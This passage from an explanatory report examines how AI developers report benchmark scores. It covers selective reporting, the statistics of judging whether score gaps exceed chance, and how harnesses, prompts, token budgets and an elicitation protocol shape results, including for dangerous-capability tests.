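Some of these benchmarks are public, so anyone can run them, but others are private. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) gives the example of "Expert-SWE (Internal)", on which OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 and 68.5% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI gave no scores for other developers' models and didn't describe what the benchmark contains. The improvement may well be real, but nobody outside the company can check it or compare it with other models' results.

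A developer can also have a good reason to build its own test. OpenAI built its newer version of ExploitBench because it was concerned about contamination, even though GPT-6 Astra already had a perfect score on the old one. A developer's own test is more believable when it can't improve on the model's existing score than when it puts the model first.

Evidence is mixed on whether models do better on benchmark questions written by models from the same developer. *SemVerBench* (2026), a test of the rules for combining software versions, found no model with a statistically significant advantage on such questions. Google's Gemini scored 70.0% on its own questions and 83.9% on those from other developers' models. But only 60 questions came from each developer's models, and GPT-4.1's 10-point advantage on its own questions was too uncertain to be evidence either way. In *BenchBench* (2026), most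 model families did slightly better on their own questions, while Claude and the Chinese model family Qwen3 did worse. *BenchBench* cautions that a family may simply write harder questions.

Grading looks riskier. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of real scientific requests, used three language models as judges, two of which were also being tested. The paper measures how much higher each of those two scored its own answers than the other judges did, after correcting for the judge's overall strictness. The difference was negligible for xAI's Grok 4.5, but for GPT-5.6 Sol it was about twice the gap between first and second place on the leaderboard, even though the judges didn't know which model had written which answer. GPT-5.6 Sol also ranked another OpenAI model second of nine, while the other two judges ranked it fourth.

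None of these studies covers the choice of what to test, which probably matters most. A company that has spent a year improving its model at spreadsheets will naturally think of spreadsheets when it designs a test of office work. It may also keep revising the tasks until the results look sensible, and results are most likely to look wrong to the company when its own model does badly.

### Good and bad reasons for dropping a result

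Developers usually give one of three reasons for leaving a result out: the benchmark is saturated, its tests are faulty, or something broke during the run. Any of these can be true, but each can also be a convenient excuse for omitting a poor score.

Saturation is the easiest explanation to check, because the last published scores should be close to the maximum and to each other. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no published scores on MMLU or on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500. Several leading models had already passed 90% on MMLU, so dropping it is reasonable. But Indian developers report their strongest results on MMLU and MATH-500, and readers can no longer compare those results with the latest American models. The paper also warns that a developer may skip a benchmark because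 of cost or marketing.

A developer's objection to a faulty test deserves more suspicion when it first appears beside a disappointing score. In February 2026, two months before it launched GPT-5.5, OpenAI published its reasons for abandoning SWE-bench Verified, so the missing score for that model doesn't look like a reaction to a bad result. It also helps to check whether the developer applies the same standard to benchmarks on which it does well. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert questions. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of that benchmark's appearances in launch announcements came after this report. Developers evidently use benchmarks with known faults, so a fault alone doesn't explain why a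 developer drops one.

Results left out because of technical failures need the most detailed explanation, since the tasks on which a run breaks may be harder than the rest. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it claimed that the model led Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), OpenAI added that Fable's leaderboard result leaves out nine tasks on which a fallback model was used. Leaving those tasks out is defensible if the aim is to measure Fable itself, but a customer would get the fallback model on them. A careful report would give the score with and without the excluded tasks, list them, and apply the same rule to every model.

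A reader can do much of this checking by comparing a developer's new launch table with its previous one and marking every benchmark that was dropped. The reader can then look for those scores in the system card, on the benchmark's leaderboard and in competitors' tables. If an outside tester has since run the new model and found an unremarkable score near the maximum, the omission was probably innocent. If the score is lower than the previous model's, the developer should explain why it was left out.

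### Registration, core sets and full records

Medicine dealt with a similar problem by requiring researchers to register a clinical trial and its analysis plan before the trial starts. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes the same for AI tests. Evaluators would register their goals, methods and planned analysis in advance, then document and justify any change. According to the paper, the largest developers' system cards give very limited information about whether a model was also tested on benchmarks whose results went unreported. Reed and colleagues found that details of method were missing as well.

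Registration is easier to get round in AI than in medicine. A developer can run most benchmarks in private and then register only those with good results, whereas a drug company can't run a large patient trial quickly and secretly before registering it. A plan is more convincing if it covers models that don't exist yet, for example by promising to report the same 15 benchmarks for every release over the next year. It's also more convincing if an outside tester runs the tests. Carro and colleagues allow changes to the plan, which seems necessary because a benchmark can become useless within months.

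A fixed core set of benchmarks takes the choice of benchmarks away from the developer. Artificial Analysis already takes roughly this approach, running the same benchmarks on every developer's models. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places GPT-6.2 Astra behind Fable 5.2 overall. Astra leads on one science benchmark, Terminal-Bench-Science, and Fable leads on another, CritPt, so either developer could have made its model look like the best at science by reporting only the benchmark where it led. However, developers know what is in a core set and can train for it, and its benchmarks eventually saturate. They need regular replacement, preferably with old and new benchmarks both in use for a while so that earlier and later scores can be compared.

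Publishing every run would stop developers from reporting only the best of ten, but it is unrealistic because they test many intermediate versions during training, and full records could reveal unreleased products or, in biology and cybersecurity, dangerous details. Ganhotra proposes a more modest rule, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would list what the benchmark's reviewers removed, the unstated requirements in its tests and its safeguards against leaks, and would include a second score for any cleaner subset. Ganhotra wants the same for companies' internal benchmarks, where it would help most.

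A short summary would largely solve the problem of unreported runs. If developers A and B each stated how many variants and runs they had tried, along with the lowest, average and highest scores, readers could compare the averages and ignore the lucky runs.

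## Checking whether a difference is larger than chance

Even if developers A and B both report honest averages, A's four-point lead could be due to chance. A benchmark score varies by chance with which items happen to be in the benchmark and with how the model performs on each run. More runs reduce only the run-to-run variation, and published margins of error sometimes cover only that variation.

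### Luck with items and luck with runs

A benchmark with 500 tasks contains only a sample of the tasks it could have included. Another 500 of the same kind would slightly raise some models' scores and slightly lower others. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a statistical guide from Anthropic, therefore treats the tasks as random draws from a much larger, imaginary pool.

Two runs of the same model on the same task can diverge at a single word and end with different results. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs in which a model, with its randomness setting at zero, had to add a method to the web framework Django. The first 93 tokens (words or word fragments) of its reasoning were identical in both runs. Then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first run, the model looked in a single file and put its patch in the wrong place. In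 the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

For a single run scored pass or fail, one formula covers both kinds of luck. If a model solves a share p of n items, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

A's score of 80% on 500 tasks has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, and B's score of 76% has a standard error of 1.9. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score, so A's runs from 76.5% to 83.5%.

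Averaging over K runs changes the formula to

SE = √((item variance + run variance/K)/n).

Item variance measures how much the model's chance of success differs from item to item, and run variance measures how much its result on the same item changes between attempts. Testing more items reduces the error that both add to the average score, but repeating the same items reduces only the error from run variance.

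After one run, the scores of the two 80% models from the pass@k example both have a standard error of 1.8 points. After 25 runs, the standard error falls to 0.4 points for the model that solves each task four times out of five. It stays at 1.8 points for the model that always solves the same 400 tasks, because that model's score varies only with which tasks the benchmark contains.

Real models fall in between. Bjarnason and colleagues ran Devstral-2, a coding model from the French company Mistral, ten times on SWE-bench Verified. It averaged 63.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. The formula gives a total standard error of 2.2 points for one run, so about 1.8 points must come from the items (the squares of the two parts add up to the square of the total). Averaging ten runs therefore reduces the total only from 2.2 points to 1.9.

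Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median variation they saw, nine runs per model are enough to detect a two-point difference reliably, and 36 are enough for one point. Those numbers apply only to comparing models on the same 500 tasks. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, a study from Meta, Wang (2025) criticises the confidence intervals in the Terminal-Bench paper for covering variation between runs but leaving out variation from the choice of tasks.

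### Is A's four-point lead real?

If the two models' results are independent, their squared standard errors add:

SE of the difference = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²) = √(1.8² + 1.9²) ≈ 2.6 points.

Dividing the lead by its standard error gives z, which here is 4/2.6, or about 1.5. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96, which would happen only 5% of the time if the two models were equally good. A's lead is therefore not statistically significant. Its 95% interval runs from about −1 to +9 points, so B's model could be slightly better.

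But A and B used the same 500 tasks, and models tend to find the same tasks hard. If the benchmark happens to contain many easy tasks, both scores rise and the difference hardly moves. A paired comparison takes this into account by subtracting a term that depends on r, the correlation between the two models' results across items:

SE of the difference = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2r × SE(A) × SE(B)).

With r = 0.5, the standard error falls to about 1.9 points and z rises to about 2.2. The difference between the same two scores is now significant, with an interval from 0.4 to 7.6 points.

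Only the tasks that one model solves and the other fails help show which model is better. The same two published percentages could come from very different numbers of these tasks.

| How the results overlap | Both solve | Only A solves | Only B solves | Neither solves | SE of the difference | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The models never fail the same task | 280 | 120 | 100 | 0 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
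| Independent results | 304 | 96 | 76 | 24 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 347 | 53 | 33 | 67 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| A solves every task B solves | 380 | 20 | 0 | 100 | 0.9 | 4.6 |

A 20-task lead of 53 to 33 is harder to attribute to chance than one of 96 to 76. A's lead is significant only if the correlation is about 0.4 or higher.

A correlation of 0.5 is a reasonable guess. Wang compared many pairs of models on SWE-bench Verified and other benchmarks, and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of one model's score. The formula gives this result at r = 0.5 when the two models' standard errors are equal. Readers who have only two percentages from the same items can use 0.5 as a rule of thumb, at least for benchmarks that score answers as right or wrong and for models with similar scores.

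Pairing also makes extra runs more useful. It cancels much of the random variation from the choice of items but none of the variation between runs, so variation between runs is usually the larger source of noise in a paired difference. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With one unpaired run each, two typical models scoring around 50% must differ by 11 points for the result to be significant. Pairing reduces that to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over many runs reduces it to between 2 and 4.

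### The missing item-level results

Calculating the correlation requires knowing which tasks each model solved, which developers seldom publish. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases (2026)*, a position paper, argues that every benchmark run produces these records but testers routinely discard them once they have the overall score. *Certifying Compressed Language Models (2026)* checked 16 sources that called a compressed model equivalent to the original. None had released the item-level results needed to repeat the comparison, though a file covering a few thousand items would take up only a few megabytes.

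Cost is therefore a poor reason to withhold question-level results. Contamination is a better one, since publishing a private benchmark's questions and answers could spoil it, but a list of task numbers marked pass or fail reveals very little. Some public leaderboards already release question-level results, which allowed Wang to study so many pairs. The position paper's archive, OpenEval, holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models in a common format.

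If A and B publish only percentages, a cautious reader has to use the unpaired formula or guess the correlation. Without pairing, the benchmark has to be much larger. Testers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which they call 80% power. For a difference d, the number of tasks needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p(A)(1 − p(A)) + p(B)(1 − p(B)))/d²,

where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For 80% against 76%, this gives about 1,700 tasks per model. With pairing and a correlation of 0.5, about 840 would do.

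So 500 tasks are too few for either a paired or an unpaired test. If A's model really is four points better, the unpaired test will find a significant difference only about one time in three, and the paired test a little under 60% of the time. Any significant lead the unpaired test finds for A will also be larger than the true one, because a lead must be at least 5.1 points to count as significant.

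Many current coding benchmarks are even smaller. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ran seven models five times each on 100 tasks written by practising engineers. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 63.7%, but the difference was not significant. The paper also notes that four models on the DeepSWE leaderboard are within 0.9 points of each other, which is one task out of 113.

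### Related items and many models

The formulas so far assume that each item is drawn independently. Many benchmarks break this assumption because they include several questions about one text, or one problem translated into several languages. A model that misreads the text may get all of its questions wrong, so ten such questions provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

Clustered standard errors correct for related questions by adding a term for how similar the results are within each group. Miller calculated them for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On MGSM, which has 250 math problems, each in ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, it roughly tripled, so DROP was about as informative as 1,000 unrelated questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by 10%.

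Coding tasks can cluster too. The original SWE-bench drew all its tasks from twelve Python projects, and a model that knows one project well may do better on every task from it. If A and B's 500 tasks are clustered in a similar way, and this adds just 10% to the standard error of the difference, z falls from 2.16 to 1.96, which is right at the usual 5% significance threshold.

The choice of sampling unit can change which models a benchmark can tell apart. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, compared 15 models on MMLU, using 100 questions from each of 57 subjects and 100 versions of the prompt. When they treated every answer as independent, they could tell all the models apart. When they treated the subjects as a sample from a larger range of subjects, they could no longer separate some of the models, and any of three could have been fourth.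 Which result to use depends on whether the ranking is supposed to hold for subjects that MMLU doesn't cover.

A launch table also compares several models at once, and each pair of models is another chance of a false alarm. Four models make six pairs. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) reports a simulation of four equally good models in which at least one difference came out "significant" 19% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

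The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. It reduced the false-alarm rate in the simulation to about 4%. Holm's method is a little less strict because it applies the Bonferroni limit only to the strongest result and relaxes it step by step for the rest. Mandujano Reyes also compared six small open models on 1,497 real questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and three still did after correction with either method.

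Even with pairing, A's lead over B has a p-value of about 0.03, meaning that equally good models would show a gap at least this large about 3% of the time. If A and B are the only models compared, this is significant at the usual 0.05 limit. If A's developer publishes a launch table of six models and makes claims about all 15 pairs, the Bonferroni correction lowers the limit to 0.0033, and A would need a lead of about 5.4 points.

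A statistically significant difference can also be too small to matter. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest choosing a margin, such as two points, and testing whether the lead exceeds it. Even with pairing, A's lead is only about one standard error above two points, so it fails that test.

### This benchmark or tasks of its kind

How much uncertainty to report depends on what the score is meant to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published in February as NIST AI 800-3, separates two quantities that developers often report as one. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the particular items in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all items of the same kind. Chance in which items were included adds uncertainty only to generalized accuracy, because benchmark accuracy treats the items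 as fixed.

A release decision nearly always needs generalized accuracy. Someone planning an attack will not stick to the problems in the benchmark.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 AI models on three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks), and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test). They compared averages with generalized linear mixed models. These regressions estimate each AI model's ability and each item's difficulty, treating the difficulties as random draws from a common distribution.

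NIST's *New Report* shows that the methods gave similar scores on GPQA Diamond but different margins of error. The usual formula, the standard deviation divided by √n, gives margins that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. Its margins are valid for generalized accuracy, but running each item several times narrows them, and the mixed models narrowed them further. Some pairs of AI models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a developer can truthfully report a significant lead that may not carry over to new questions.

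The narrower margins depend on extra assumptions, such as how item difficulties are distributed. Analysts can check some of these assumptions against the data, which can also reveal problems with the benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for models. That could mean that different things are hard for people and models, or that the labels are wrong.

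Mixed-effects models also separate the chance variation that comes from the choice of questions from the variation between repeated runs. A group of AI models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading small tables and one about spotting invalid arguments. On the table task, the models answered each question more consistently across runs, but their scores varied more from question to question. Extra runs would therefore make the score more precise mainly on the argument task, while extra questions would matter more on the table task.

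### What a small benchmark can hide

Epoch AI tested how much prompts and temperature affect scores on GPQA Diamond, where developers' own scores match independent ones fairly well. It ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss at high reasoning effort with different settings, and average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Epoch AI found no significant difference between the settings, and scores varied by a similar amount when it repeated the test with the same implementation.

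GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a six-point difference is about 12 questions. For two single, unpaired runs, the standard error of the difference would be 4.2 points, which gives a z of 1.4 and an interval from about −2 to +14 points. The result is compatible with no difference between the settings, but also with an effect larger than most of the gaps in a launch table.

Extra runs would help only to a limited extent. Miller works through an example that also has 198 questions and assumes a correlation of 0.5 between two models' underlying success rates. The smallest difference a paired test can reliably detect is 13.2 points with one run per model and 7.5 points with ten. Under the same assumptions, even unlimited runs would reduce it only to about 6.6 points. A real six-point difference could easily go undetected on a benchmark of this size.

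Readers should be suspicious of "no significant difference" as a safety argument, because a small benchmark makes that result easier to get for a developer B that wants to show its model is no more dangerous than developer A's. The upper end of the confidence interval for the difference in scores is more informative, because it shows how much more capable B's model could still be.

### Errors that don't average out

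These calculations account for chance, but they can't remove an error that pushes every run in the same direction. When Epoch AI tested gpt-oss through different hosting companies, one route failed to pass on the reasoning-effort setting correctly, so the model performed the same at all three effort levels. Repeating those runs would have given a more precise score for the wrong configuration.

Differences between harnesses cause the same problem on a larger scale. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed results from 22 agent benchmarks and measured how reliably they rank models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for fixed combinations of model and harness, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for the underlying models, because some models gain more than others from a particular harness. Nine of the benchmarks had only two or three harnesses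 each. Even an infinite number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10, because extra tasks don't average out the effect of the harness.

Suppose A and B tested their models on 50,000 shared tasks and still found a four-point gap. The standard error would be about 0.2 points and z would be above 20. If three of the four points came from A's better harness, the larger sample would not remove them.

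## Choosing prompts, tools and compute for a fair comparison

One way to find out how much of A's lead comes from its harness is to run B's model in the same harness. If B's model scores 79% there instead of 76%, A's lead shrinks to one point. But A's model might score 74% in B's harness, two points behind B's model. The ranking can therefore depend on which harness is used, even when both models run in the same one.

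The alternative is to give each model the set-up that suits it best, which again results in 80% against 76%. The same choice applies to prompts, tools and computing budgets, and the right option depends on what the comparison is for.

### Identical conditions or the best for each model

Giving every model the same prompt, tools and compute budget is meant to isolate the model's effect on the score. No developer can win by spending more time on the set-up, and anyone can repeat the test. Epoch AI considers a standard harness usually sufficient for comparing models, and warns that customising the harness for each model invites hill-climbing, which means adjusting the set-up until the benchmark score rises. The maintainers of SWE-bench run every model in their own mini-SWE-agent and deliberately don't tune it for higher scores. CAIS uses the Terminus-2 harness, which gives models a command line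 and no special tools.

A plain harness isn't necessarily neutral. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* acknowledges the argument that developers train models to work well with specific tools or in a specific harness. If so, a plain harness favours models trained in a similar one.

Some settings can't be made identical across developers. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI models at "high" reasoning effort and Anthropic models at "xhigh" in the same harness. Each developer names its own effort levels, so the same name may stand for different amounts of reasoning.

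A shared harness can also hide real differences. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) found this with the benchmark ComtradeBench. The task is to download records page by page from an unreliable simulated data service, remove the duplicates and submit the rest. The original harness itself retried failed downloads, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script without any language model scored 96.8.

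Zhang and colleagues then left those decisions to the models and compared the submitted records with the correct ones, which the original grader had never done. Eight models that had been indistinguishable now scored from 0 to 0.974 on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither change alone was enough to produce this spread. The zeros probably exaggerate the difference in judgement, because the weakest models also failed at the mechanical task of writing out the records.

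The argument for testing models under their best conditions is that this measures what people can actually get from them. A programmer who pays for Claude will probably use it in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, rather than in a harness kept plain for a leaderboard. Epoch AI therefore thinks that assessing the frontier of capability requires testing the leading products, despite the extra engineering and the loss of reproducibility.

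Testing each model under its best conditions favors the model whose set-up received more work. If developer A's engineers spend a month tuning the set-up for their own model and an afternoon on developer B's, part of the resulting gap in scores comes from the unequal tuning. Readers can't adjust for this unless they know how much work went into each set-up.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) suggests, as a compromise, choosing a fixed set of standard harnesses in advance so that each model has a reasonable chance of doing well in at least one. Epoch AI does something similar on SWE-bench Verified by giving every model both an Anthropic-style file editor and an OpenAI-style tool for applying patches.

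The most informative design runs every model in every harness. Harness-Bench, described by Zhang and colleagues, does this with eight models and six harnesses. For A and B, this design would give scores of 80% and 79% in A's harness, and 74% and 76% in B's. From these scores, readers would conclude that the two models are close and that A's harness is better, which neither developer's launch table would show.

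### What a release decision needs

NIST published a draft guide to automated benchmark tests, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) lists the draft's principles for designing a test: comparability, external validity (resemblance to real use), cost control and performance optimization (NIST's term for elicitation). Comparability and performance optimization conflict whenever one set-up doesn't suit every model. The draft also notes that "high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best- or worst-case behavior".

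The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science resolves the conflict by separating scoring from generation in its July 2026 guide, which builds on NIST's draft. Scoring must always use the same criteria and the same graders for every model, because otherwise a difference in scores may reflect only a difference in grading. Generation covers the prompt and settings under which a model produces its answers, and how far testers should standardise these depends on their purpose. Testers who want to know what a model is capable of need conditions that bring out its best performance, because a model that fails with an unsuitable prompt might still succeed with a suitable one.

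The guide leaves agents mostly to other documents, but the distinction between task and elicitation works for them too, provided the task includes what agents are allowed to do. NIST recommends that evaluators standardise these permissions, which makes results more comparable and cheating easier to catch. Permission to search the web for the answer, for example, is part of the task rather than part of elicitation, because a model that may search is taking a different test from one that may not.

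OpenAI's playbook makes the same division by type of claim. To claim that a model can do a certain kind of task, evaluators should use the strongest credible set-up, with the harness, tools and budget that a capable user would choose. To claim that one model outperforms another, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and use shared harnesses. If each model has its own optimised set-up, the report should call the result a comparison of systems.

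A release decision mostly depends on claims about whether someone could cause serious harm with a model, and that person can use a better harness than the evaluator's. METR (2024), a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, told evaluators to use the highest-performing combination of model version and harness they had. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers who sign it to use elicitation that is at least state-of-the-art and matches both the expected use of the model and the abilities of people who might misuse it.

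Elicitation errors can lead testers to overestimate or underestimate a model, with very different consequences. If they overestimate it, the developer adds unnecessary safeguards or releases the model some weeks late. If they underestimate it, the developer releases the model with too few safeguards, and the public then has months to find the better set-up that the testers missed. Nobody can recall a model once other people have downloaded its weights. OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure" when the claim is about capability.

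Incentives also make underestimation more likely. A developer has good reason to tune hard for a launch table, but less reason to do so for a weapons test in which a high score could delay the release. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared what developers reported about elicitation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all described using extra compute, tools and special harnesses in some dangerous-capability tests. The institute found no mention of such methods from the other five companies.

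A high score can exaggerate the danger if the test used a budget that no plausible attacker has, or a prompt fitted to the exact test items. OpenAI makes the point about budgets when discussing safeguard tests. A developer can still investigate a worryingly high score before release.

### Prompt, reasoning effort and tools

For short questions, the wording of the prompt now matters little for most reasoning models. Popular testing libraries present GPQA Diamond differently. One includes the instruction to "think step by step" and another doesn't, and default temperatures range from 0 to 1. Epoch AI found no significant effect of such choices, though a test with only 198 questions could miss small effects.

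Agents are more sensitive to how a prompt is written. Princeton researchers tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and report that agents often cope well with real technical failures such as timeouts, but can fail when an instruction is reworded without changing its meaning. A single missing instruction can also make a correct solution fail. Epoch AI's prompt for SWE-bench Verified tells the model not to change the project's tests, because the grader uses the original ones. Without that instruction, a model might sensibly rename a function, update the tests to match, and score zero.

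More reasoning usually raises scores, especially in advanced mathematics, according to the international network. But TinyFish's *What a Benchmark Score Actually Contains* reports that extra reasoning lowered agents' scores more often than it raised them on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Princeton's comparison of agents. Testers who want a model's best score therefore have to try several effort levels, and should choose between them using items that don't count towards the final result.

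The interface through which a tester sends requests to a model can affect its benchmark score. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer interface instead of its older one, which most other companies imitate. The Chinese developer MiniMax reports a difference of 23 percentage points on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, between its own interface and the common one. Epoch AI, which collected both figures, concludes that testers need each developer's recommended software to avoid underestimating a model. A tester who uses the common interface for every model to be fair could easily misrank MiniMax's. Both figures come from companies that sell the interfaces, so independent tests would be useful.

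### The harness

Zhang and colleagues ran the same models in the four harnesses that come with tau-bench. Changing the harness moved one model's score by as much as 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1 and changed the models' ranking. Tau-bench grades whether the agent achieved the right outcome, so poor grading doesn't explain the shift.

Improving a shared harness can raise models' scores. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page records a major upgrade on February 12, 2026, to the harness, computing environments and token limits. When Epoch AI retested key models, their performance improved "significantly", and its default graph now leaves out results from before the upgrade. Anyone who had compared one of Epoch AI's older scores with a developer's own would have attributed some of the harness's faults to the model.

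The new harness is still a simple loop in which the model takes one action, then receives the result and a reminder of how many tokens it has left. The model may use up to 2 million tokens of new text and 20 million tokens of text stored from earlier steps, limits that models rarely reach unless they get stuck. Epoch AI changed several things at once, so it's unclear which change helped most.

The improved set-up didn't necessarily close the gap with developers' own results. gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a blog post about the upgrade, gives GPT-5.1 a score of 68% in Epoch AI's harness and 76.3% in OpenAI's report. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks and OpenAI has generally run 477, which in the most extreme case could account for about four of the eight points. Reasoning effort may have differed too, so gu-log goes too far in attributing the whole gap to the harness.

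Performance on long tasks depends especially on how the harness handles memory. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and an agent that works for hours produces far more than that. Some harnesses use compaction, which replaces the older part of a session with a summary. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 does better on simulated computer networks when its harness uses compaction. A tester who gave every model the same harness without compaction would underestimate GPT-5.5, but perhaps not its competitors.

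### Token budgets and attempts

McFadyen and colleagues measured how benchmark scores change as the budget grows. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They ran six models that OpenAI and Anthropic had released between May 2025 and March 2026 in one harness on five benchmarks, with up to 100 tasks from each. Every attempt could use millions of tokens and submit up to 999 answers. In half of the attempts, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right. In the other half, it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved.

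The table gives the average gains in percentage points, except for HealthBench's larger budget, where the gain is in the benchmark's own points. The two kinds of gain overlap, so they can't be added together.

| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Gain from larger budget | Gain from repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
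| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (coding) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench Hard (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The gains on the two coding benchmarks are small because testers already use generous budgets there, not because budgets are unimportant for coding. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the institute's budget research, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the same two benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models had practically stopped improving before they reached the usual budget, which is small. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain because the experiment used only 12 of that benchmark's problems.

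The gains from repeated answers are also somewhat overstated, because McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any of a model's answers was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. A doctor with a medical question has no answer key and wouldn't know which answer to keep. When the researchers counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench.

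Feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam. Letting the model answer repeatedly added 25.2 points if it learned whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points if it didn't. Whether a test should allow such feedback depends on whether the real task provides it. Someone who asks for a diagnosis usually doesn't find out immediately whether it is right. An attacker finds out at once whether an attack on a computer has worked, so a test with many attempts and clear feedback is more realistic for cyberattacks.

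Cybersecurity is also where the effect of large token budgets is best documented. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports tests in which AISI and the security company Irregular each gave models 10 to 50 times the usual budget on their private cyber tasks. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, and models from November 2025 gained more than older ones. An attempt with up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so almost any attacker could afford it.

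A low token limit cuts off long tasks first. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs grows with the time a skilled person would take. One of its simulated network attacks, "The Last Ones", would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI also estimates time horizons, which here mean the length of cyber task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, the estimate was about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models benefit more from a high limit, so the choice of limit also affects the apparent speed of progress. Across the past year's models, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the higher limit.

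AISI still uses the limit of 2.5 million tokens to track models over time, because without it the latest models succeed too often on its narrow cyber tasks for AISI to calculate their time horizons. This is a reasonable use of identical conditions, since a tight limit keeps a test hard enough to rank models. But a safety argument that quoted the 2-hour figure as the most a model can do would be badly wrong.

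Testers must also decide how to divide the token budget. They can allow one long attempt, in which a model can notice and correct its mistakes, or several short ones that each start from scratch. In McFadyen and colleagues' experiment, several short attempts worked best on questions without tools, such as those in Humanity's Last Exam, and worst on tasks where the model builds up work in a computer environment. Two developers can therefore both use 10 million tokens per task and still run quite different tests.

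### An elicitation protocol

Trying many settings again raises the risk that the best result is due to luck. The international network's remedy is to split the items into three parts that don't overlap.

The exploratory set has perhaps two to five items. Testers experiment with these by hand, read what the model does and fix misunderstandings. They can also check at this stage that the model works properly. If its results are far below published ones, the cause may be a faulty connection or a hosting company that runs a degraded copy.

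Testers use the tuning set to compare prompts, effort levels, tools and harnesses. The network suggests putting 70 to 80% of the items in this set as a starting point. Testers log every setting they try, including the ones they discard, and note what they changed, why, and how the score moved. After choosing a configuration, they run it on the evaluation set, the remaining 20 to 30% of items, which they haven't looked at before, and report only the score from that run.

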